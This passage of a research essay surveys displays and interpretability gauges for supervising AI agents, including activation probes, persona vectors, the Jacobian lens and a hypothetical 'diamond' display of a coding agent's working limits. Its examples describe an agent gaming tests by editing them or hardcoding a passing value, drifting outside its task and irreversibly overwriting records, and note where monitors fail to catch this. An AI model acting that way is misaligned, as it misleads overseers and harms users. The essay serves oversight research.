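| The plan is a note in the agent's context | Nothing, unless the agent rewrites the note | What the agent last wrote |
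| The software checks each action against the current step | It records the action, blocks it or asks the user | The current step and every departure |
| The plan is a workflow that the software runs | The agent cannot change the order of steps | The step the software is executing |

In the last arrangement, the displayed step is a stored value that determines what happens next, like an autopilot's target altitude. Low-code platforms such as n8n and Zapier already work this way. Users connect operations in a diagram, and some operations can call a language model. The model still determines how it carries out its step, so the display shows the order of the steps more reliably than what happens within them.

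To measure deviation, someone has to translate the plan into conditions that software can check. "Fix failing test" is too vague, because it permits both correcting the code and editing the test. "Correct the discount in the checkout code" could translate into permission to read any file, run the tests and edit one named file. If the agent then takes 11 permitted actions and tries to edit the test, the software can detect that edit at once, without interpreting the agent's reasoning. The display should name the action instead of showing a percentage, because a deviation rate of 1 in 12, or 8%, would look harmless on a gauge.

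An agent can follow the plan and still do the work badly. It could stay within the permitted file and add a rule that returns 90 whenever the price is 100. The test would pass and the agent would not have deviated from the plan, but customers with any other price would still pay the wrong amount. The plan itself might also be wrong, especially if the user approved it without reading it closely.

A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. Wu and colleagues note that an explicit workflow may limit the agent to the operations its platform supports. The agent may also learn things during the work that nobody knew when the plan was written. If the shop really had raised its discount to 19%, the software would block the correct repair until someone changed the plan. Wu and colleagues also cite research on how often an agent should ask for confirmation: frequent questions interrupt the work, but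 waiting until the end lets errors accumulate.

To avoid these restrictions, Wu and colleagues draw the workflow only after the agent has finished. The diagram therefore does not constrain the agent, but it comes too late to show a deviation while the agent is working. Users can still adapt the workflow for a related task. In the study, adapting the workflow and adapting the earlier prompt did not differ significantly in success, time or difficulty. Participants tended to prefer the workflow when only small changes were needed, which suggests that fixed plans suit repeated work better than investigating an unfamiliar bug.

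A fixed plan also makes it easier to present information at the right time. Li and colleagues recommend giving people reasons and intentions during planning and brief signals during execution. The user could read the plan carefully once before the work starts, then see only the current step and any attempt to depart from the plan. Unlike the full reasoning text, this display would fit on a status card.

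## Gauges driven by a language model's internal activations

An agent's written plan and reasoning may leave out what drives its actions, so researchers have tried to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model from Meta, computes 5,120 of these numbers for every token at every layer. Software can turn them into a gauge that updates while the model works. So far, the gauges researchers have tested with users show the model's character traits and its guesses about the user, which are easier to find in the activations than its goals.

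### From activations to a reading

A trait or goal has no known location in a language model, unlike an autopilot's target altitude, because nobody assigned meanings to the model's activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. A designer therefore has to search the activations for a pattern that accompanies the trait or goal.

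One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect activations from texts whose property they already know, such as formal and casual letters, and fit a weight to each activation. The probe multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum z through the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A persona vector requires no classifier. Researchers run the model many times under an instruction to show a trait and many times under the opposite instruction, then average the activations in each set. The persona vector b is the first average minus the second. To score a new text with activations a, they project a onto b:

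s = a·b / |b|

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |b| is the length of b.

Suppose a model has only three activations, and a new text produces (2, 1, 3). The formality probe has weights (0.4, −0.9, 0.3). The average activations are (3, 0, 2) when the model is told to write formally and (1, 1, 0) when it is told to write casually.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
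| Probe: weighted sum | 0.4 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 | 0.8 |
| Probe: logistic function | 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁸) | 0.69 |
| Persona vector b | (3, 0, 2) − (1, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 2) |
| Length of b | √(4 + 1 + 4) | 3 |
| Persona score | (2 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 3 | 3 |

A dashboard could display either result as a percentage, but the percentages would mean different things. The 0.69 is the probe's estimate of how likely the text is to be formal, which is reliable only for texts like those in its training set. The score of 3 has no natural unit, so the designer might divide it by the highest score among the test texts. If that was 6, the gauge would show 50%.

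A score of zero may not mean neutral either. In the example, the average casual text scores (2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 3 = 0.33, so a gauge that treats every positive score as formal would label it slightly formal. The designer can correct this by measuring from the midpoint between the two averages.

### A chatbot's guesses about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an early prototype that adds a live panel to a chat with LLaMa2Chat-13B. The panel shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. Users can also set an attribute themselves, for example by changing the gender to male, and get a new answer.

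To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable records, so they had language models role-play 13,900 conversations. To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the gender of this user is", and applies the probes to the activations at its last token. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on role-played conversations kept out of training.

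The gauges were less accurate with real people. Nineteen participants asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel matched their reported age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, but there were only 11 women and 8 men, so the size of that gap is imprecise. The role-players were told to make the user's gender apparent, so they probably gave stronger hints than someone who just wants an itinerary.

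One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, although he had not mentioned his gender. The panel showed that the model took him for a woman. Chen and colleagues observed several such cases, in which the reading was wrong about the user but apparently right about the model. When a man asks what to wear, the model may take him for a man or a woman, and the panel may report that correctly or incorrectly.

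| Panel | Chatbot's suggestion | Guess about the user | Reading of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Suit | Right | Probably right |
| Female | Dress | Wrong | Probably right |
| Female | Suit | Wrong | Doubtful |
| Male | Dress | Right | Doubtful |

The 78% figure counts the second row as an error and the fourth as a success, but a display of automation state should be scored the opposite way. Similarly, on the 737 MAX, a display of the angle of attack that MCAS was acting on would have been most useful when that angle was wrong.

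Chen and colleagues tested the connection between the panel and the chatbot's answers by altering the chatbot's activations, though they did not count how often the panel matched the answers. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. They got two answers to each question, one with the activations shifted along the probe's weights toward one group and one with them shifted toward the opposite group. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. GPT-4 succeeded on 80 to 93% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, the chatbot suggested direct flights to Hawaii before the shift, but claimed there were none after a shift toward low socioeconomic status.

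Participants found similar effects themselves, and nearly half identified some form of bias. When one set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel was right about them. Discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust, and in these cases participants had good reason to trust the chatbot less.

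### A forecast of a chatbot's character

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors to help people design their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's character, but cannot easily foresee all its effects. For instance, an instruction to be supportive may produce a chatbot that agrees with everything.

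The researchers built eight persona vectors for a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Five were for ordinary traits such as empathy and formality, and three were for risks: toxicity, sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and hallucination (making things up). For each vector, they combined five pairs of opposite instructions with 40 situations to produce 400 responses. A second language model rated the responses, and the researchers discarded those that did not show the intended behaviour.

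The tool scores the activations at the last token of the system prompt and draws the scores as a sunburst, a ring of wedges with longer wedges for stronger traits. The jagged outline is an emergent feature, so users can see that some of a character's traits are much stronger than others without reading any values.

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues had another model write prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the requested level explains, ranged from 0.34 for hallucination to 0.90 for the best trait. These figures may overstate the gauge's accuracy, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose which layer to read. The test also compared the scores with what the prompts asked for rather than what the chatbot then did. Shorter prompts received stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the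 gauge responded to something besides character.

Eighty people then wrote prompts for an emotional support chatbot and predicted its traits. Forty-two of them saw the sunburst before a ten-minute chat, and the rest did not. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated.

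"Misjudged" here means that participants' predictions differed from the gauge. Karny and colleagues did not check the predictions or the gauge against the conversations. The predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits, so participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their errors were in the trait's absolute level, and a gauge with a misplaced zero or a stretched scale would produce such errors even if people predicted the behaviour perfectly.

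After the chat, people who had seen the sunburst rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not (p = 0.042). They also found the sunburst helpful and wanted to use it again. But they revised their prompts no more often than the others, ended up with similar characters and were no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour.

The added trust, if real, therefore seems unwarranted. Both groups used the same model with similar prompts, so their chatbots probably deserved about the same trust. The evidence for an increase is also weak. The difference in trust was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the two groups' ratings, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups.

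A remark by one participant suggests a better use for the sunburst, which is to warn users before an error occurs. This person had asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, but the sunburst showed that the prompt had not made them a priority, and the chatbot later gave false information. However, the sunburst is a forecast based on the system prompt and stays the same during the conversation, so it would not show a chatbot becoming more flattering over an hour. To show automation state, the software would have to take a new reading with every reply, as TalkTuner does.

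### Information that is present but unused

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still read an activation that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose one activation is positive whenever an agent edits a test, but the later layers don't use it. A probe that puts all its weight on this activation will detect every edit, yet changing the activation will never change what the agent does. The gauge will work as long as the activation matches the behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation the two may stop matching, and the gauge won't show that they have.

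Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used activation patching to find out which activations affect a model's answer. They gave models a row of objects and a series of instructions for rearranging them, and the models had to work out the final order. They ran each model on two series that differed only in the first rearrangement, then ran the second series again with some activations copied from the run on the first.

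Suppose that the model's output favours the first series' answer by 4 points in the first run and disfavours it by 4 in the second. If the output favours that answer by 2 points after the copying, the copied activations have restored

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

or three quarters of the difference. If they had restored none of it, they would not have mattered for this answer, however much a probe could read from them.

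Probes trained where readings are most accurate may not be the best ones for changing the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate as gauges, but shifting the activations along the probes' weights changed the answers more reliably, on 93 to 100% of the questions.

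In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research. A dashboard could increase that risk, because its users see a percentage without the experiment they would need to interpret it.

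### Reading a plan before the model carries it out

A language model can hold a short plan in its activations before any of it appears in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes what the researchers saw when the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the activations already represented words that rhyme with "grab it", and the model wrote the next line to end in "rabbit".

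*What's the Plan?* (2026) reports similar planning in many other models. Adding a suitable vector to the activations changed the rhyme, so the planned sound influenced what the model wrote. The same method also changed answers to questions. The paper also points out that unfaithful reasoning is evidence of a plan, because a model that argues for a hinted answer must already represent that answer before it writes the argument. A gauge might therefore detect an influence that the reasoning text leaves out.

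An agent may work toward a goal for hours, which takes a longer plan than rhyming a single line. Longer plans are easier to study in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes that predict, for each square, the directions in which the player and the boxes will move. The researchers also edited the activations to alter the predicted plan and measured how often the network's moves changed to match.

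*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a different Sokoban network. Its probes were more accurate in later layers, but edits to the plan were very successful in the first layer. The paper suggests that the network forms a plan early and then refines it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that one network solved 4.7% more puzzles when it was given time to plan by receiving the opening position ten times before its first move.

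A display for such a network would be easy to draw, with arrows on the board showing the planned route of each box, much as Furukawa's lines showed the routes of his robots. The arrows would truly display intention, because changing the plan changes the moves. But the researchers knew in advance that any plan would consist of moves between squares, and they could label each example by watching what the network did next. Nobody can list all the goals that a coding agent might have. Norman's objection to programmed alarms applies here too, because a probe for "rewrite the test to make it pass" exists only if somebody has thought of that goal and collected examples.

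### Words that a model is ready to say

A method published in July 2026 avoids choosing the labels beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J. The current activations h then give a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

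scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words the model is ready to output if the occasion arises. This method is called the Jacobian lens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When it copied an unrelated sentence after being told to work out 3² − 2, the lists included "nine" and then "seven". Researchers also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model they had trained to write malicious code. If a word like "trick" appeared next to a status card reading "Updating the discount test", the user would have a good reason to open the log.

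The researchers also tested which part of the activations drives what the model reports. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They divided the activation pattern for each sport into a part that the lens can read, typically only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. Before the model answered, they replaced one part of the pattern for its choice with the same part of the pattern for another sport. Replacing the readable part brought the new sport into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5%, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size. Most of the information about the sport therefore had little effect on the answer.

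However, a model's reports and its other behaviour may have different internal causes. In another test, the model had to continue a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. It chose a suitable one, but "adjective" appeared on the list only when the question asked for the part of speech, so the model was using a property that the lens did not show. Anthropic says that models can speak fluently and recall simple facts without the part that the lens reads, and need it mainly for more complex reasoning. A lens could therefore miss a habit that requires no deliberation, which might include editing a failing test.

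The opposite error is also possible. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared on the lists more often than when they did not mention it. The word "delete" could therefore appear on the list for an agent that is following instructions never to delete customer records.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 layers, so an agent that writes 34 tokens a second would produce 850 lists a second. Someone would have to select or summarise them, with the same risks as summarising an agent's text.

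The paper compares the readable part with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* A display's usefulness depends on whether its words help people predict what the agent will do, not on whether the model has a conscious workspace.

### The computing cost of a live gauge

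Probes require little arithmetic. TalkTuner distinguishes 12 groups of users, so a full reading takes 12 × 5,120 = 61,440 multiplications. The model needs about 13 billion to process one token, or roughly 200,000 times as many. The main overhead comes from getting the activations out of the graphics processor without delaying the model.

In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much collecting a model's activations slows it down. Many existing tools make the model wait while they copy each set of activations to the computer's main memory. With one such tool, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token even under a light load, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without it. The researchers' own software, DMI-Lib, quickly copies the activations within the graphics processor, then moves the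 copy to main memory while the model continues working.

DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8% to the time for processing large batches of requests. When the model answered requests as they arrived, the overhead averaged about 6% at moderate load. PyTorch hooks, a common general-purpose method, added 34 to 60% in a comparable batch test. Reading from most points in the model left its output bit-for-bit identical, but reading some attention values slightly changed the rounding.

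These figures assume that the software reads a moderate amount. In the most demanding test, reading all 325 available points made the model take about seven to eight times as long, because the activations accumulated faster than the connection to main memory could carry them. An operator can then accept the delay or let the software skip some requests. A gauge that misses readings should mark the last one it received as stale, as the Agent Status Protocol does for an agent that stops sending heartbeats.

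The computation needed for a gauge that reads one layer is therefore not a serious obstacle, at least in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters like those in the main tests. Access to the model's activations may be a bigger one. Chen and colleagues had to use an open model to get them. A company that rents a closed model would depend on the provider to supply the gauge. Somebody would also have to recheck the probes, and probably retrain them, whenever the model changed.

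### An accurate reading of the wrong quantity

Every language model computes the probability of each token it writes, so reading this internal quantity requires no probe. Some coding tools have highlighted improbable tokens on the assumption that these are more likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested such highlighting with 30 programmers. Each programmer corrected three pieces of code written by OpenAI's Codex model: one with no highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer would most likely edit.

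One piece of code was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The likely-edit version highlighted only that zero, while the low-probability version highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A token can have a low probability because many alternatives would be equally good, as with a variable name.

| | No highlights | Least probable tokens | Likeliest edits |
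|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit: 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting likely edits made programmers significantly faster than highlighting improbable tokens, but only marginally faster than no highlighting. With likely edits highlighted, programmers also added significantly less code of their own than with no highlighting. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting improbable tokens had no benefit over no highlighting on any measure, even though the probabilities were exact. Exact readings of a model's activations could be similarly unhelpful if they don't relate to a decision the user has to make.

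To make the likely-edit highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked earlier participants to correct the same three pieces of code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. No ordinary tool would have these corrections, so the experiment shows how useful good highlights can be, but not that software can produce them for new code.

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers oversee an agent better when they get the information they need when they need it than when they simply get more information. Their tool, which uses no activations, maps a software project and marks the parts that a coding agent has just changed. In a test with 16 developers, half of whom had the map, both groups understood the project about equally well on the main measure, and those with the map trusted the agent less.

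Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general version of their highlights could be trained on records of how programmers edit suggested code. The equivalent for coding agents would be a record of which of the agent's changes developers undo or rewrite. A gauge trained on that record would predict where a person is likely to have to step in, even if nobody can read the agent's goal.

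## Displaying an agent's working limits instead of its intentions

Ecological interface design did not originally require knowing anyone's intentions. The DURESS display revealed a leak by comparing the flows with the water level, whatever the operator or an automatic controller was trying to do. Seppelt and Lee's triangle showed how much braking the situation required, not what the cruise control would do next. A display for a coding agent could likewise show the project it is changing and the limits it should stay within. Software can detect which files have changed, which tests fail and which permissions the agent has used, even if the agent's written plan is wrong.

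Showing an agent's working limits is useful because they can be measured even when nobody can read its goal reliably. Intentions are still worth showing where the automation stores them, as process controllers do.

### A proposal without a test

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, recommend ecological interface design for tools such as GitHub Copilot. They argue that these tools shift people from producing work to checking it, as earlier automation did to pilots and plant operators. Their proposed interface would show how a code suggestion affects other parts of the program. It would also present several levels of detail together, from a plain outline to the finished code, so that users could look at whichever they needed.

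Both ideas fit the method well, but much of the rest of the proposal is about fitting the tool to users' expectations and habits rather than to the constraints of the work. Simkute and colleagues did not do a work domain analysis or build an interface, and the benefits they cite come from aviation, medicine and driving.

No published study seems to have followed up the proposal by analysing an AI agent's work domain, designing a display from the analysis and testing it with users. Some related work makes constraints explicit for the AI system rather than for people. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), designers identify the constraints of a field and supply them to the model in a usable form. Gao's *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (2026) uses Gibson's concept of affordances to make the controls on a web page clearer to agents, but defers evaluating the benefit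 to people. A post by the Swedish research institute RISE comes closer to the supervisor's problem. It describes people who steer several agents from separate terminals, and raises the question of what they need to see, when, and at what level of abstraction.

### An illustrative hierarchy for a coding agent

The following example is an illustration. Nobody has built or tested this display, and all the numbers are invented.

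A user asks an agent to correct the discount in a shop's checkout code. The system boundary includes the project's files and tests, the shop's database, the network, and the agent's tools and permissions. The agent's reasoning is outside the boundary, so it appears only as a source of actions, much as the people who use the water in DURESS appear only as a demand. The abstraction hierarchy then shows the designer where to look for each variable.

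| Level | In the workspace | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The discount works and nothing else breaks | Tests that used to pass and now fail |
| Abstract function | Starting files plus recorded edits give the present files; some effects are permanent | Changes without a recorded edit; actions that cannot be undone |
| Generalised function | Checkout, invoicing, refunds and the links between them | Lines changed outside the checkout |
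| Physical function | Editor, command line, database access and other tools | Permissions used, out of those granted |
| Physical form | Files, running processes and network connections | Names and locations, on request |

Software outside the agent's control can measure all five variables.

- **Edits outside the requested area.** The user marks the checkout files before the run. The software compares the project with a copy saved at the start and counts the changed lines everywhere else.
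- **Broken tests.** The software runs the tests as they stood at the start and counts those that have stopped passing. An agent cannot improve this number by rewriting a test's expected value.
- **Actions that cannot be undone.** Examples are sending an email and overwriting records that have no backup. A count works better than a percentage here. One such action among 20 is 5%, and after 180 more harmless actions it is only 0.5%, although the damage is the same.
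- **Permissions used.** Correcting the discount requires no access to the database, so the first use of that permission is a reason to look.
- **Unexplained changes.** The software applies the agent's recorded edits to the saved copy and compares the result with the actual files. The two should be identical. If they differ, something else has changed the files, such as a script that the agent ran or a second agent.

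The display combines four measures in a diamond. The top corner moves outwards as tests break, the right corner as edits spread, the bottom corner as irreversible actions accumulate and the left corner as the agent uses more of its permissions. The software divides each value by its limit before drawing it, so a single dashed diamond marks all four limits. The user sets the first three limits, and the fourth is the number of permissions granted. The outline connecting the four current values is solid while every change can be traced to a recorded edit, and broken otherwise.

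A run produces a small shape near the centre as long as it stays within its task. If it drifts, a spike appears as an emergent feature, and the spike's direction shows the kind of drift.

### A run that drifts

Suppose the user sets limits of 40 outside lines, four broken tests and one irreversible action, and grants ten permissions.

| After action | Lines changed outside the checkout | Broken tests | Irreversible actions | Permissions used | Unexplained lines |
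|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 48 | 52 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

The agent first corrects the checkout code, and the shape is a short stub pointing left. The agent then decides that the shop rounds prices badly and rewrites a rounding function that invoices and refunds also use. Two invoice tests break. The top corner is now halfway to its limit, and the right corner is nearly halfway.

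By action 40, the agent has edited the invoice and refund code until those tests pass again, and the top corner has returned to the centre. The right corner, however, is 30% beyond the dashed line. The outline has also broken, because a formatting script changed 12 lines that don't appear in any recorded edit. The agent then overwrites old invoices in the shop's database to match the new rounding, and the bottom corner jumps to its limit.

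A status card would have read "Busy" throughout, and the to-do list might still have shown "Correct the discount". Someone who followed only the tests would have been reassured at action 40. The diamond showed a first useful sign by action 25, when the user could still easily reverse everything.

However, the sign does not prove a mistake. If the rounding function did cause the wrong discount, editing it was the right repair, and the shape would have looked the same. The requested area is also only the user's guess about where the repair belongs. The bottom corner has a different weakness. It moves from zero to its limit in one step, so the user gets no advance warning. The software would therefore have to hold an irreversible action for approval before the agent carries it out.

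### Stating what must stay the same

The closest existing system is TaskVM ("task virtual machine"), designed for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how TaskVM represents a task by the state of the applications instead of a list of steps. For each item, the interface shows the value the user wants, the value now on the screen, and whether the item has to stay as it is. For example, when a user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must not.

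The task counts as complete only if the observed state meets both requirements:

valid = (observed state matches the desired state) and (observed state preserves the protected items)

A separate verifier checks this from fresh screenshots, so the agent's own report is not enough. TaskVM also labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A reversible action, such as ticking a box in an unsubmitted form, can be fully undone. A compensatable action can only be counteracted, for instance by sending a correction after a mistaken message. An irreversible action, such as completing a payment, can be neither undone nor counteracted. Before a rollback, the interface lists which effects will remain.

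In an automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents that used the same model. It took more than twice as long as either. Its advantage was clearer when a task called for restoring an earlier state. TaskVM succeeded in four of six such trials, while the ordinary agents failed in all eight of theirs. The verifier and the agent used the same model, so they could misread a screen in the same way.

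Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, once with TaskVM and once with a chat window beside a view of the screen.

| | Chat window | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Felt able to correct and redirect the agent (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.56 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Participants who used rollback | 2 | 11 |
| Correct answers about the state of the task | 73.3% | 84.8% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 25.8 points | 13.2 points |
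| Median time to intervene | 65.7 s | 85.3 s |
| Interventions that had succeeded by the end | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

The increases in perceived control and trust were significant. The gain in understanding is much less certain, because only eight people answered questions under both conditions. The agent's recorded behaviour was the same with both interfaces, so the increase in trust did not reflect any improvement in the agent. People may reasonably trust a system more when they can reverse its mistakes, but a replay cannot show whether the reversals would have worked.

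Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 succeeded only with the chat window, one failed with both and nobody succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how individuals intervened. But if success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, the chance that nobody would succeed with both would be about one in a billion. The assignment of tasks or the scoring probably explains more of the pattern, so the equal success rates are weak evidence about either interface.

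TaskVM requires users to say what must not change, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge takes work. People will also tend to protect only the items they think of. The coding illustration avoids some of that work by counting every change outside the requested area, but it also flags harmless changes.

### A map without limit lines

Vibe-GUIDE, the project map that Chou and colleagues tested with 16 developers, covers another part of the hierarchy. It divides a program by what each part does, so a developer sees a module for budget alerts instead of a list of files. A language model identifies the modules, the relations between them and the files that belong to each. A module blinks while the agent works on its files.

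Both groups earned 44 points in total for understanding their own changes, but they had learned different things. The developers with the map earned 37 of their points for explaining how parts of the program relate and 7 for saying exactly where the code was, while the others earned 27 and 17. Knowing how the parts relate is probably more useful for supervision, since a developer can search for a forgotten location. The developers without the map also slowed down as the project grew, taking a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for those with it. Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison and treat it as exploratory.

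The map was less successful at helping developers monitor the agent. One developer lost track during long stretches of autonomous work, and all eight who had the map admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The map shows where the agent is working but doesn't mark the limits of where it should work. If users could select the module that a request concerns, a blink in any other module would be an early sign that the agent was drifting from the request. However, the modules are a model's interpretation of the project, and the map is meant to have no more than eight, so in a large project the agent could drift a long way within a single module without the map showing it.

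### Controls that move by themselves

Both of these interfaces are on a screen, where they compete with the user's other work. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose physical buttons and switches that change with the state of the system. A button could pop up to suggest the next action, or retract when pressing it would be unsafe. A button that connects a generator to the power grid could become easier to press as the two synchronize, so an operator would feel how close they were. In a chemical plant, the cover over the emergency stop could open as pressure nears its limit.

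An agent's pause button could similarly rise from the desk as the diamond's longest corner approached the dashed line. It would take up no screen space and would put the warning and the means of responding in the same place. Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes but have not tested them with users.

Such a button could still go unnoticed, as the control wheel of the China Airlines 747 did. A cover that snaps open is harder to miss than a wheel that turns slowly, but it opens at a threshold, so it is closer to a discrete alert than to a continuous display.

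### Work without conservation laws

Bennett and Flach found that ecological interface design had worked best where physical laws constrain the work, and software has few equivalents. One is comparing recorded edits with the actual files. This check is as exact as a mass balance, but it only finds unrecorded changes and can't show whether a recorded change is wrong.

Some office work has constraints of its own. In double-entry accounts, total debits must equal total credits, and in scheduling, nobody can attend two meetings at once. A letter or a slide presentation has almost none. Yang and colleagues restrict their approach to structured work because tasks such as video editing do not divide into separate values to be changed or protected. They also note that a new travel date on the screen does not prove that the airline has processed the change.

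A designer can often use the request itself to work out a relation that the results should satisfy. Suppose the request is to fix checkout code that never applied a 10% discount, and the shop replays 1,000 past orders through the old and new code. If 200 of those orders, worth 10,000 in total, qualified for the discount, the fix should lower their total by 1,000 and leave the other 800 orders unchanged.

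| New code | Result of the original test | Total for the 200 orders falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the discount once | Passes | 1,000 |
| Applies the discount twice | Fails | 1,900 |
| Returns 90 whenever the price is 100 | Passes | 50, if five orders cost exactly 100 |

In the last row, every corner of the diamond could be near the centre because the edit is inside the checkout, the tests pass, and the agent has used no unusual permission. But the gap between 50 and 1,000 still exposes the trick. A display could draw the expected and actual changes as two bars joined by a line, like the funnel in DURESS. The relation is weaker than a law of nature, because someone has to work out the expected effect correctly for each request.

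### No fixed end to an agent's competence

An AI agent has no fixed limit like the cruise control's 0.28 g, because its ability varies with the task, the wording of the request, the state of the code and the version of the model. The dashed diamond marks what the user will accept, not what the agent can do, so an agent may stay inside it even when it badly misunderstands the checkout code.

A display of working limits therefore cannot show when the agent will need help, as the lines in Seppelt and Lee's display did for drivers. The diamond shows users how far the agent has gone beyond its task and how much of its work they could still reverse. This information is useful because it does not depend on predicting the failure. A confused agent that has changed only two files does less harm than one that has changed 50.

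Past results could give a rough estimate of an agent's competence. Simkute and colleagues report that errors are particularly likely in long code suggestions, so the size of a change may help predict them. Suppose a team has accepted 90 of 100 small changes without corrections, but only 24 of 40 that touched more than ten files. The display could shade the region above ten files to show that the agent succeeds there about 60% of the time. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%, and a new version of the model would make the record out of date. Shading suits this estimate better than a line because there is no sharp boundary to draw, as was the case with rain in Seppelt and Lee's display.

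### Harm that looks normal

Counts at the lower levels of the hierarchy cannot reveal harm that lies entirely in what an action means. An agent whose job is to answer customers, for example, may send 200 emails a day. If one of them gives a customer someone else's address, the number of emails, the permissions used and the volume of data all look the same as on any other day.

A designer can automate checks for some harms that depend on the meaning of an agent's output. For example, the software could compare every address in an outgoing message with the record of the customer who will receive it, and display any mismatch. Such checks catch only harms that somebody has anticipated. To catch others, a person or another model has to read what the agent wrote, or researchers have to find a useful signal in its internal activations. A display of the agent's limits can help reviewers decide which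 runs to examine first, but they should still sample runs for which it shows no warning.

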